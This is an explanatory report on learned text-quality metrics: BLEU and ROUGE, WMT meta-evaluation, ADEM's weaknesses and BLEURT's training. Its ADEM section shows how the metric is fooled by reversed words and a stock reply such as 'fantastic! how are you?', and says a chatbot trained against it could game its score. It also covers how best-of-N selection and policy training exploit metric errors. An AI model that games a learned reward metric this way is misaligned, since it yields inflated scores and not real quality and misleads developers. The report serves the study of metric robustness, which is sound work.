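# Learned Evaluation Metrics Trained on Human Judgments of Text

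## What a learned metric is and how it is tested

A learned evaluation metric is a model trained on human judgments to score the quality of generated text. Researchers use such metrics for machine translation, summarization, dialogue and other text generation tasks that have many acceptable answers. The people who supply the judgments, called raters, score texts one at a time, compare them or mark their errors. The trained metric estimates the score a rater would give to a text nobody has rated.

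Developers want an automatic score because human evaluation is slow and expensive, while a program can score a system's output after every change. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) pointed out that human evaluation could take weeks or months, but developers of translation systems needed to check the effect of daily changes. Human evaluation is still costly. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators judging English–Japanese translations, who needed about 78 seconds per paragraph when they saw one translation at a time and about 54 seconds when they saw three side by side. At the faster rate, one pass over 20 systems and 100 paragraphs takes about 30 hours of professional work for a single language pair.

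### Counting shared words

The first widely used automatic scores count the n-grams (sequences of n words) that the generated text shares with a reference, which is a human-written text for the same input. These scores are not trained on ratings.

BLEU, the metric of Papineni and colleagues, starts from precision: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word counts at most as many times as the reference contains it. Without that limit, an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would get a perfect 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". With the limit it gets 2/7. BLEU computes this precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four values, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

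BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 when the output is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Without it, a very short output such as "of the" could reach perfect precision.

For summaries, the usual counterpart is ROUGE. *ROUGE* (2004) describes a package that counts the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a computer-written summary shares with human-written ones. It emphasizes recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers. One variant, ROUGE-L, measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin (2004) showed why order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share the same n-grams with it, so plain n-gram counting gives them equal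 scores. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 3/4 and the second 2/4. Another metric in this family, chrF, counts sequences of characters, so "improved" earns partial credit against "improve".

None of these counts measures meaning. If the reference is "the patient did not improve", the wrong output "the patient did improve" matches on all four of its words, although it means the opposite. The correct output "the patient got no better" matches on only two of its five words. Counting longer sequences does not fix this. Two of the three word pairs in the wrong output occur in the reference, compared with one of the four in the correct output. A version of BLEU that used only single words and pairs would give the wrong output 0.64 and the correct one 0.32. ROUGE-L would give them 4/5 and 2/5.

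Full BLEU gives both sentences zero, because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to score a whole test set, with counts pooled across sentences, and acknowledged that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgment. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out when all systems get the same treatment. In their test, BLEU ranked three commercial systems and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did, though the five had widely spread BLEU scores, from 0.05 to 0.26. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) cites several later studies in which word-overlap metrics correlated poorly with human judgment, particularly when the systems compared were about equally accurate, which is the case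 that matters more to developers.

### Human judgments as data

Instead of counting words, researchers can collect judgments from people and fit a model to them. Translation researchers have collected these judgments in four main ways. The table's last column gives the years for which WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, offers each kind of data from its earlier metric and translation contests.

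| Protocol | What the rater does | What comes out | WMT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison or ranking | Puts two or more outputs for the same input in order | An order, with no absolute level | 2008–2015 |
| Direct assessment (DA) | Gives one output a single number | A score from 0 to 100 | 2016–2022 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error with its severity and category | A sum of penalties | 2020–2024 |
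| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks each error with its severity, then gives the output a number | Marked errors and a score from 0 to 100 | 2025 |

In MQM, the final score is calculated from the errors the rater marks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual weights as −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major error. A translation with two awkward phrases marked as minor and one reversed meaning marked as major would score −7. ESA drops the error categories, which saves time, and lets the rater set the final score on a slider. In the 2025 contest, the guidance put "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100.

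Pairwise comparison is easier for raters, who do not have to decide what 70 out of 100 means. But a system compared only with strong systems will lose more often than it deserves, so the organizers need either a full set of comparisons or a statistical model to correct for this. Pairwise comparison is still the dominant method outside translation, and most reward models, which are learned metrics used to train other models, are based on it.

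The choice of raters and instructions also determines what a metric can learn. Papineni and colleagues had two groups of ten judges rate translations. The English speakers, who rated only readability and fluency, found one human translator clearly better than the other. The Chinese speakers, who could also check the meaning against the source, found no statistically significant difference between the two. A metric trained on the English speakers' scores would learn a preference that the Chinese speakers' scores do not clearly support.

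Raters also disagree with each other. In the large campaign by Zouhar and colleagues, two professional translators scoring the same translation on the 0–100 scale differed by 20 points on average when they saw translations one at a time, and by 17 when they saw three together. WMT's 2026 contest took its human scores from contrastive ESA, the protocol that shows several translations on one screen.

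### Word overlap, embedding similarity and training on ratings

Some metrics fall between counting words and learning from human ratings. They use a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore uses embeddings to match words in the output with words in the reference, then computes precision and recall from how similar the matched words are, whereas BLEU requires exact matches. YiSi-1 works in much the same way and gives more weight to rarer words. Both metrics can give credit for "better" when the reference has "improve", but neither fits its scores to human ratings. The negation in the patient example is probably still a problem for both, because deleting "not" leaves every other word with a near-perfect match.

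To train a metric on ratings, developers usually start with a pretrained language model. They then adjust its parameters to reduce the gap between its predicted scores and the raters' scores, commonly measured as the squared difference averaged over all the rated examples. BLEURT, a translation metric from 2020, and COMET-22 are both examples. COMET-22 combines embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference, and its developers trained it mostly on direct assessments from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. In this report, "learned metric" means only a metric trained on human ratings. This excludes BERTScore and YiSi-1, which contain a learned language model but were not trained on human judgments of quality.

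Sellam and colleagues describe the benefits and risks of training a metric on human ratings. A trained metric can follow the ratings closely and learn properties that nobody has written a rule for, such as fluency or faithfulness to the source. But it relies on the texts it scores being similar to those in its training data. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift. A metric that compares embeddings using fixed rules relies less on this similarity and may do better where ratings are few.

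Learned metrics also differ in their inputs. Reference-based metrics compare the output with a human-written reference. Reference-free metrics, also called quality estimation in translation, use only the output and its source. COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET-22, is reference-free. Such a metric can score a translation at the moment a user asks for it, when no human version exists, but it has to infer the meaning from the source alone. References also vary in origin. In 2025, professional translators wrote WMT's references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. For 2026, according to WMT (2026), the references are machine translations that people have corrected, or texts that the organizers generated and selected automatically.

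### Testing a metric against raters

Researchers test a metric by how well its scores agree with human judgments it has not seen in training. They call this meta-evaluation and do it at two levels. At the segment level, they check whether the metric scores individual outputs as raters do. A segment is one unit of text, formerly a sentence and now often a paragraph. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and check whether the metric ranks the better system higher.

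A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which depends only on order. Suppose raters give four texts A, B, C and D the scores 90, 70, 60 and 20, and a metric gives them 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Four texts form six pairs. The metric orders five of them as the raters do and swaps one, B and C. Tau is the share of pairs in the human order minus the share in the opposite order:

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

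A tau of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a complete reversal. Sellam and colleagues computed tau on the sentence-level ratings of translations into English from the 2017 WMT contest. On average, a sentence version of BLEU reached 0.32, and the stronger of two BERTScore versions reached 0.58. Leaving ties aside, this means BLEU ordered about 66% of the pairs correctly and BERTScore about 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

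Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly, which is 5/6, or 0.83, in the example above. Without ties, it carries the same information as tau, which equals twice the accuracy minus one. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) defines pairwise accuracy for both pairs of translations and pairs of systems. The WMT metrics contest adopted it for systems in 2021. Earlier contests had used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts that researchers moved away from Pearson's correlation after work in 2020 showed how strongly it depends on outliers. One very bad system in the pool can produce a high correlation even if the metric cannot order the good ones.

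*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies for 21 metrics on the 2022 English–German test, which had 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs. They range from 0.63 to 0.81, so even the best metric ranked almost one pair in five differently from the raters.

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, and WMT adopted it in 2024. Instead of marking a metric right or wrong on each pair of systems, it compares two p-values, one from the raters' scores and one from the metric's. Each p-value shows how likely chance alone would be to produce a lead at least as large as the one observed. A metric therefore loses credit if its scores show a clear winner where the raters' scores show a near tie, or the reverse, even when both put the same system ahead.

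A metric's results at the segment and system levels can differ greatly because averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a metric's errors on single segments are random and typically amount to 15 points, the error of an average over 400 segments is typically 15/√400, or 0.75 points. A metric can therefore be poor on sentences and still useful for comparing systems. But if it scores one system 3 points too high on every segment because it favours that system's phrasing, the average will also be 3 points too high, however large the test set is.

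Researchers also need to check that a metric's agreement with human ratings comes from assessing the translation. Some source texts are easier to translate than others, so a model could predict many ratings from the source's difficulty alone. The WMT organizers therefore include a baseline that uses only the source, and a strong result for it would be a warning sign. For the segment-level ranking, they compare only translations of the same source. Neither precaution can reveal errors in the ratings themselves, and because meta-evaluation measures agreement with raters, a metric that reproduces their mistakes gets credit for them.

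### The WMT contest

Most tests of translation metrics take place at WMT, which has run a translation contest since 2006 and has tested metrics on the entries since 2007. In a typical year, research groups and companies submit translation systems, the organizers add publicly available ones, and all of them translate the same texts. Metric developers score the translations without seeing the human ratings, and the organizers then compare the scores with those ratings. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic scoring systems on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. The 2026 edition covered 21 language pairs, and its announced baselines still included BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, alongside recent general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

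The contest also supplies much of the training data for the next generation of metrics, so a learned metric normally scores texts that are newer than, and somewhat different from, those it was trained on. MetricX-25, an entry in the 2025 contest, was trained on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023 and scored the output of 2025 translation systems.

### Comparing systems, choosing outputs, training systems

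Developers use a learned metric in three ways, each more demanding than the last. The first is to compare finished systems. The metric only has to rank them correctly, and random errors on single segments largely average out. Most meta-evaluation tests this use.

A metric's errors do more harm when it is used to choose among outputs. In best-of-N selection, a system produces N candidate texts for the same input, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That text may be the best one, or it may be the one whose quality the metric overestimates most. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner's score will then be about 9 points too high on average. Averaging over many inputs does not remove this error, because the selection favours overestimates on every input. Kocmi,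 Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the metric-based ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* might favour systems that had used such metrics to select their outputs. The official ranking came from human evaluation.

Training a system on the score puts the most pressure on the metric. Over many rounds, the developer changes the parameters of the text-generating model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. Unlike best-of-N, which only picks from the original system's outputs, training can move the policy toward texts that the original system would hardly ever have written and that no rater has judged. Any feature that raises the score without raising quality, such as a favoured phrasing or a certain length, can become more frequent with each round. The metric's agreement with raters, measured beforehand on other systems' outputs,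 is then weak evidence of how well it scores the policy's texts.

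## ADEM: an early dialogue metric that failed simple tests

ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model) is a learned metric from 2017 that scores a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5. On held-out replies, its scores agreed with human ratings much better than word-overlap scores did, and its paper won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Two years later, another group reversed the word order of good replies and found that ADEM's average score stayed the same.

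### Why word overlap fails for dialogue

A sentence has fairly few good translations, but a remark in conversation can have many good replies with no words in common. Suppose someone asks "Why don't we go see a movie?" Both "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" are reasonable answers. If the second is the reference, BLEU gives the first a score near zero.

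Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, measured how badly this affects evaluation. They asked 25 computer science volunteers to rate 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 replies from technical-help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, then excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. On Twitter, the version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rank orders) of 0.36 with the ratings, and ROUGE had 0.12. On Ubuntu, no metric had a statistically significant correlation. The ratings from two randomly chosen halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so the task itself was not the problem.

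Even the 0.36 correlation was too high, because each utterance in the Twitter data began with a marker identifying the speaker, and BLEU counted these markers as matching words. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) removed the markers, and the correlation fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

Liu and colleagues suggested training a model on human ratings instead. They also warned that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them. Four of these researchers then worked on ADEM.

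### How ADEM computes a score

Lowe and colleagues collected 4,104 rated replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. People wrote some of the replies, and three systems produced the rest. TF-IDF, which matches words, and the Dual Encoder, a neural network, picked existing tweets, while HRED, another neural network, wrote its own replies. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers bought only one rating per reply so they could cover more replies with the same budget. They used 2,872 examples for training, 616 for tuning and 616 for testing, and no conversation in the test set appeared in training.

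ADEM takes the conversation so far (the context), a reference reply and the reply to be scored. It turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, with an encoder made of two recurrent neural networks. The first reads an utterance piece by piece and condenses it into a vector. The second reads the utterance vectors in order and combines them into one vector for the whole text. The researchers first trained this encoder to predict the next utterance in Twitter conversations, then kept it fixed while training ADEM on the ratings. They also compressed its vectors from 2,000 numbers to 50.

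ADEM then computes the score:

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

Here c, r and r̂ are the vectors for the context, the reference and the reply. M and N are 50-by-50 tables of learned weights, and α and β are constants that put the initial scores between 1 and 5. At the start of training, M and N leave the vectors unchanged, so the formula gives a higher score to a reply whose vector resembles those of the context and the reference. Training adjusts the weights so that other combinations of features can raise or lower the score. For a given context and reference, the score is a weighted sum of the reply's 50 numbers, minus a constant.

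Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

loss = Σ (score − human score)² + γ‖θ‖

θ stands for all the weights in M and N, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because M and N contain 5,000 weights, more than the number of training ratings. Without it, the model could fit the training ratings almost perfectly and learn little that carries over to new replies.

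### Agreement on the test set

On the test replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the human scores, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE and 0.12 for BLEU computed on single words and word pairs. This was a large improvement, but ADEM still accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the human scores.

At the system level, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the same version of BLEU. But Lowe and colleagues compared only four "systems", one of which was the human writers, and four points can easily fall close to a line by chance.

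They also retrained ADEM without each of the four reply sources in turn and tested it only on replies from the omitted source. The Spearman correlations were 0.22 for human replies, 0.19 for TF-IDF, 0.15 for HRED and 0.03 for the Dual Encoder, compared with 0.43 on the full test set with all sources in training. The researchers concluded that ADEM generalized to every source except the Dual Encoder. However, the drop suggests that much of ADEM's agreement with raters may have come from telling the four sources apart. Some drop was likely in any case, because replies from one source probably vary less in quality than replies from all four.

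### What happened when researchers changed the replies

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, applied the metric to another set of Twitter conversations, in which every reply had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. They first had ADEM score each reference as the reply, then changed the replies and scored them again. In the table of main results, the fourth column gives the Pearson correlation between scores before and after the change, and the last gives the share of replies whose score rose.

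| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correlation with original scores | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 64% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 68% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 47% |
| Words reversed | 2.75 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 49% |
| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 38% |
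| Only nouns kept | 2.73 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 87% |

Reversing the words changed individual scores, as the correlation of 0.52 shows. But about half of the replies scored higher and half scored lower, so ADEM's scores depended on word order without being consistently lower for the wrong order. Removing the punctuation changed the scores almost as much, although people hardly minded it and rated a sample of 150 such replies at 4.83 on average. The researchers did not have people rate the reversed replies, but raters would be very unlikely to give them full marks.

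In one of their examples, the context is "do you want to watch a movie today?" and the reference is "will it rain tonight?" An exact copy of the reference scored 2.22, while the same words in reverse order, "? tonight rain it will", scored 2.7. Repeating the context back as the reply scored 3.03 on average, more than the genuine replies did. The stock reply in the table's last row scored higher than the genuine reply 87% of the time, so a chatbot trained against ADEM could raise its score by giving that reply to every message.

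The scores were also tightly clustered, with about 72% of the original replies within 0.34 points of 2.75, although people had rated all of them highly. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM's scores stayed too close to the average, and attributed this to the squared error used in training. Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so a model minimizes it by predicting near the average when it is uncertain. A metric can still rank replies perfectly within a narrow range, but changes as trivial as removing punctuation caused much of the variation in ADEM's scores within that range.

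Sai and colleagues also searched for replies that ADEM overrated. For each context, they used ADEM to score about 470,000 real tweets and kept the highest-scoring one. These tweets averaged 3.93. A faster search, which used the model's gradients to find high-scoring tweets, reached 3.62. Human raters gave ADEM's top choices an average of 1.9, based on 250 samples. In one conversation, a speaker mentions getting over a cold. The genuine reply, a wish that the cold clears up soon, scored 2.9, while an offer of "an autographed one" with a link scored 3.9. This search is best-of-N selection with a very large N. The tweets it picked were ordinary human writing, so the objection that no real chatbot would produce reversed sentences does not apply here.

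The researchers traced the clustering to the scoring formula. Because the formula is linear, a reply whose vector lies between two others must get a score between theirs, even if it is the only good reply of the three. They also argued that multiplying the vectors pushes the reply vectors close together, and found that the vectors of 200,000 replies pointed in similar directions. This second argument is less convincing, because the encoder was fixed and training on the ratings could not have moved its vectors. Linearity also doesn't explain the failure on word order. The encoder reads words in sequence, so a linear formula could penalize a jumbled reply if the reply's vector recorded the jumbling. The researchers concluded that a non-linear formula might work better, and that a good metric should be sensitive to grammar and relevance, accept varied replies, rely less on the reference and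 resist attempts to fool it.

### Why the test set did not reveal the problem

The test set contained new conversations, but its replies came from the same four sources as the training data. Any feature that separated good sources from bad ones in training therefore also worked on the test set, even if it had nothing to do with meaning.

Suppose, for example, that half of the replies are short, with an average rating of 4, and half are long, with an average rating of 2. Within each half, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A metric that only checks whether a reply is short would have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, well above ADEM's 0.44. It would also rank a system that writes short replies above one that writes long replies, as the raters would. But it could not distinguish a good short reply from a bad one, and jumbling the words would not change its score.

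Lowe and colleagues reported that the raters who scored ADEM's data tended to prefer shorter replies, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and human score. Counting words would thus have predicted the ratings better than ROUGE did. The researchers adjusted the mix of training examples to stop ADEM from relying on length, but this probably did not remove the bias. In a 2019 retrospective on the website ML Retrospectives, Ryan Lowe described a student's test of ADEM on 84 handmade replies. ADEM gave short replies an average score of 3.5 whether or not they were relevant, and gave long relevant replies an average of 3.1. Lowe thought the bias arose because the people paid to write replies had kept them as short as possible.

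The ratings also contained almost no information about word order. People had written the text from three of the four sources, since the retrieval systems return existing tweets. Raters therefore saw few scrambled sentences, and ADEM had little chance to learn to give them low scores.

The team had tested ADEM on data from another study, but the paper did not report the result, which would have exposed the weakness sooner. According to ML Retrospectives, ADEM's scores did not correlate with the human ratings from the 2016 study, on either Twitter or Ubuntu. Lowe explained in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives* that he had attributed this to differences in how the two datasets were collected, and had thought the test set was what mattered.

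In a retrospective, Lowe blames the small dataset as well as the bias towards short replies. More data would probably have helped, but does not seem to be enough. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) retrained ADEM on roughly 150,000 replies labelled as relevant or irrelevant. Its scores still clustered around the middle of the scale. Their correlation with the labels was 0.40, about the same as that of BLEU computed on single words with several references (0.41).

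### What later dialogue metrics changed

Later developers deliberately included bad replies in the training data. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, including Lowe, introduced MaUdE, a reference-free metric, in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020). They trained it to distinguish genuine replies from ones with words shuffled, dropped or repeated, and from replies that belonged to other conversations. This training needs no human ratings, and BLEURT's developers used a related method for translation in the same year. On a scale from 0 to 1, MaUdE scored genuine replies 0.73 higher on average than shuffled ones, but only 0.29 higher than random replies from other conversations. Although it passed the word-order test, MaUdE was still a poor substitute for raters, since its correlation with human ratings, averaged over eight qualities such as fluency and making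 sense, was just 0.24.

Irrelevant replies are harder to detect when they reuse words from the conversation. In 2020, Sai and colleagues had people write such replies for 11,429 contexts. In one, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and a misleading reply offers the other speaker a piece of cake before the gym. The researchers also built DEB, a metric based on the language model BERT and trained further on 727 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies. DEB separated relevant replies from randomly chosen ones with 88% accuracy, but from misleading ones with only 67%, where guessing would give 50%. After training on misleading replies as well, it reached 93%. The version trained without misleading replies accepted 88% of unchanged replies and 60% of replies with their word order reversed. A rival metric with a non-linear scoring network accepted 80% of the reversed replies, so a non-linear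 formula alone does not make a metric sensitive to word order.

Researchers also changed how they test metrics. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates that each damage one quality of a text, for example by changing a name or negating a statement. They had people rate the altered texts so they could compare changes in a metric's score with changes in human ratings, instead of assuming what the right score would be. Across six kinds of text generation, the scores of the 25 metrics often did not change in line with the human ratings.

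Recent metrics based on large language models agree better with raters on dialogue. In the comparisons in *DRE* (2025), most of them correlated above 0.6 with human scores, while word-overlap metrics stayed below 0.4. Models trained to predict ratings still have trouble with new data. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) describes metrics that correlated strongly with human scores on validation data but less well on unseen dialogues. Testing metrics on deliberately damaged text also remains useful. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), language models graded answers out of 100 before and after the organizers shuffled the words or swapped in unrelated material. The average grade from Gemma-3-27b-it fell from 83 to 33, but that from the smaller Mistral-7b fell only from 62 to 55.

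## BLEURT: a translation metric built to survive better systems

BLEURT is a learned metric from 2020 that scores an English sentence by comparing it with a reference. ADEM had failed on replies that differed from its training data. Sellam and colleagues at Google, who developed BLEURT, expected that any metric trained on ratings would eventually have to score unfamiliar texts, so they added a stage of training on millions of automatically altered sentences, scored by other programs instead of people.

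### Few ratings and improving systems

People had rated far too few texts to cover everything a metric might have to score. According to *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* (Sellam and Parikh, 2020), the largest collection at the time, from WMT, had about 260,000 ratings, all of news texts. Sellam and Parikh described two kinds of distribution shift that make a metric trained on such data less accurate. In domain drift, the type of text changes, for example from news to medicine. In quality drift, the texts are better than those the raters scored, because systems have improved. For example, a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

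Suppose that most bad translations in 2015 had scrambled word order or untranslated words. A metric could then learn to predict the ratings well by detecting those two faults. If the systems of 2019 rarely make these mistakes and differ mainly in how often they choose the wrong sense of a word, the metric will be of little use for ranking them.

Good translations are also harder to rank in general. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* that even people struggle to rank systems that are very close in quality. When a learned metric agrees less with raters on better translations, the cause may therefore be its training or the harder task. Metrics that use no ratings, such as BLEU, help to separate the two. If BLEU's agreement falls just as much, the harder task is probably the cause.

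### From two sentences to a score

BLEURT's training has three stages. The developers started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. They then trained it on the altered sentences, and finally on human ratings.

To score a translation, BLEURT feeds the reference and the translation into BERT together, with a special marker in front. BERT turns the marker and every word into vectors. Each vector depends on the whole input, so the marker's vector can hold information about how the two sentences relate. A linear layer then turns this vector into a score:

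ŷ = W v + b

Here v is the marker's vector, usually called the CLS vector, W is a row of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. In the larger of the two versions, v has 1,024 numbers.

This last step is linear, like ADEM's formula. Unlike ADEM, BLEURT processes both sentences together, and training on the ratings adjusts BERT's parameters along with W and b.

The loss in the third stage is the usual squared error, averaged over N translations with human ratings y:

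loss = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The ratings came from earlier WMT contests, whose organizers standardized them to correct for harsh and lenient raters. Google Research explains in its guide to the software that most raters were asked to judge how well the output expressed the meaning of the reference. Their answers also depended heavily on fluency, so BLEURT's scores reflect both accuracy and fluency.

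Fine-tuning BERT directly on ratings already produces a good metric, as the results below show. But Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated translations to train on for the 2017 test.

### Altered sentences from Wikipedia

For the second stage, the developers needed pairs of sentences that resembled a reference and a system's output. Existing collections of related sentences might not contain the mistakes that text-generating systems make, such as omissions, repetitions and nonsensical substitutions. The developers therefore automatically altered 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia to produce about 6.5 million pairs. The original served as the reference and the altered version as the output.

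They altered the text in three ways. In mask-filling, they hid up to 15 tokens (words or parts of words), either scattered through the sentence or next to each other, and had BERT fill the gaps. The result usually reads well but may mean something different. In back-translation, a translation model turned the sentence into another language and back into English. This usually keeps the meaning but changes the wording, and the model's mistakes supply realistic errors. Finally, the developers deleted random words, up to the whole sentence, from copies of about 30% of the altered sentences. This was to prepare BLEURT for systems that cut a sentence short or return nothing.

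Nobody rated these pairs. Instead, BLEURT learned to predict the results of nine automatic measurements, which fall into four groups:

- Three existing metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, compared the altered sentence with the original. The last two supplied precision, recall and a combination of both.
- Four values measured how likely each sentence was to be a back-translation of the other, once through French and once through German.
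- A classifier estimated the probabilities that the original sentence implies the altered one, contradicts it or does neither. This is called textual entailment.
- A yes-or-no label recorded whether the altered sentence came from back-translation or from mask-filling.

The back-translation values need some explanation. To measure how likely an altered sentence z̃ is as a paraphrase of the original z, a model first translates z into French. A second model then gives the probability P of translating that French sentence into z̃. The training value is

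log P(z̃ | z) / |z̃|

where |z̃| is the number of tokens in z̃. Dividing by the length keeps long sentences from scoring badly just because they contain more words. In principle, P should add up the probabilities over every possible French translation. That is impractical, so the developers used only the most likely one.

### One sentence through the process

The table shows three altered versions that the process might produce from the invented sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932". The ROUGE values count single words, and the last column shows the label a good entailment classifier would probably assign.

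| How it was altered | Altered sentence | ROUGE precision | ROUGE recall | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-filling | The bridge closed to traffic in 1932 | 0.86 | 0.86 | Contradicts |
| Back-translation | In 1932 the bridge was opened for traffic | 0.75 | 0.86 | Implied |
| Back-translation, then word dropping | In 1932 bridge was for | 0.60 | 0.43 | Neither |

ROUGE gives the first version a higher score than the second, even though the first has the opposite meaning and the second is a correct paraphrase. The second does better on the entailment label, and probably on the back-translation values too, because a translation model is unlikely to turn the French for "opened" into "closed". BLEURT has to predict all these measurements from the same vector, so the vector must record both how many words the sentences share and whether they mean the same thing.

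The total training loss is a weighted sum over the nine tasks, averaged over M altered sentences:

loss = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ γₖ ℓₖ(m)

In this formula, ℓₖ(m) is the error on task k for sentence pair m, and γₖ is the weight of that task. The error is the squared difference for numerical values such as BLEU, and cross-entropy for labels such as entailment. Cross-entropy is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The developers tried different combinations of weights and kept the one that worked best on validation data from the 2017 contest.

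In the third stage, a new linear layer learns to predict human ratings from the marker's vector. Suppose raters gave low scores to translations that contradicted the reference. Because the second stage had already trained the model to detect contradictions, it would only have to learn from a few thousand ratings how much they lower a rating.

### Agreement with raters at WMT

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on translations into English from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. For each year they trained it on ratings from earlier contests, so the test already included a small amount of real drift in translation quality. The table gives averages over seven language pairs. The official measure for 2017 was Pearson's correlation. RoBERTa is a later language model from the same family as BERT.

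| Metric | 2017 tau | 2017 official | 2018 tau | 2018 official | 2019 tau | 2019 official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 0.324 | 0.475 | 0.228 | 0.232 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.768 | 0.329 | 0.371 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| BLEURT without altered sentences | 0.598 | 0.792 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.332 | 0.329 |
| Full BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.818 | 0.356 | 0.381 | 0.338 | 0.336 |

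On the 2017 data, BLEURT clearly outperformed BERTScore. Its lead is larger when BERTScore uses the same BERT model, with a tau of 0.625 for BLEURT and 0.533 for BERTScore. Training on human ratings accounts for most of that gap, and the altered sentences account for the rest.

Training on the altered sentences helped most when ratings were scarce. It raised tau by 0.027 in 2017, when there were 5,360 rated translations to train on, but by only 0.006 in 2019, when there were 147,691. It also helped the smaller version of BLEURT more than the larger one. In all three years, the smaller version with this extra training had a higher average tau than the larger version without it.

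The 2019 results are less clear because BLEURT had a higher tau than BERTScore but only tied it on the official measure. In 2018 and 2019, this measure compared translations of the same source and ignored pairs whose scores differed by less than 25 points out of 100. On German–English, this left 85,365 of 239,220 pairs. Ma and colleagues explained that single ratings are too noisy to settle such close comparisons. BLEURT's lead on tau therefore seems to come largely from pairs that raters scored almost equally, where chance often decides which translation counts as better.

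Sellam and Parikh described BLEURT as about 48% more accurate than BLEU on the 2019 data. That figure comes from the ratio of their tau values, 0.338 for BLEURT and 0.227 for BLEU. Ignoring ties, this means BLEURT ordered about 67% of pairs as the raters did, and BLEU about 61%.

A follow-up by Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020), *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, compared metrics at the system level on the same 2019 data. BLEURT was better at scoring single sentences, but it had no advantage in ranking whole systems. BLEURT and BERTScore both had an average Pearson correlation of 0.966 with the human scores, and a smaller BERT model, fine-tuned on the ratings without the altered sentences, reached 0.974.

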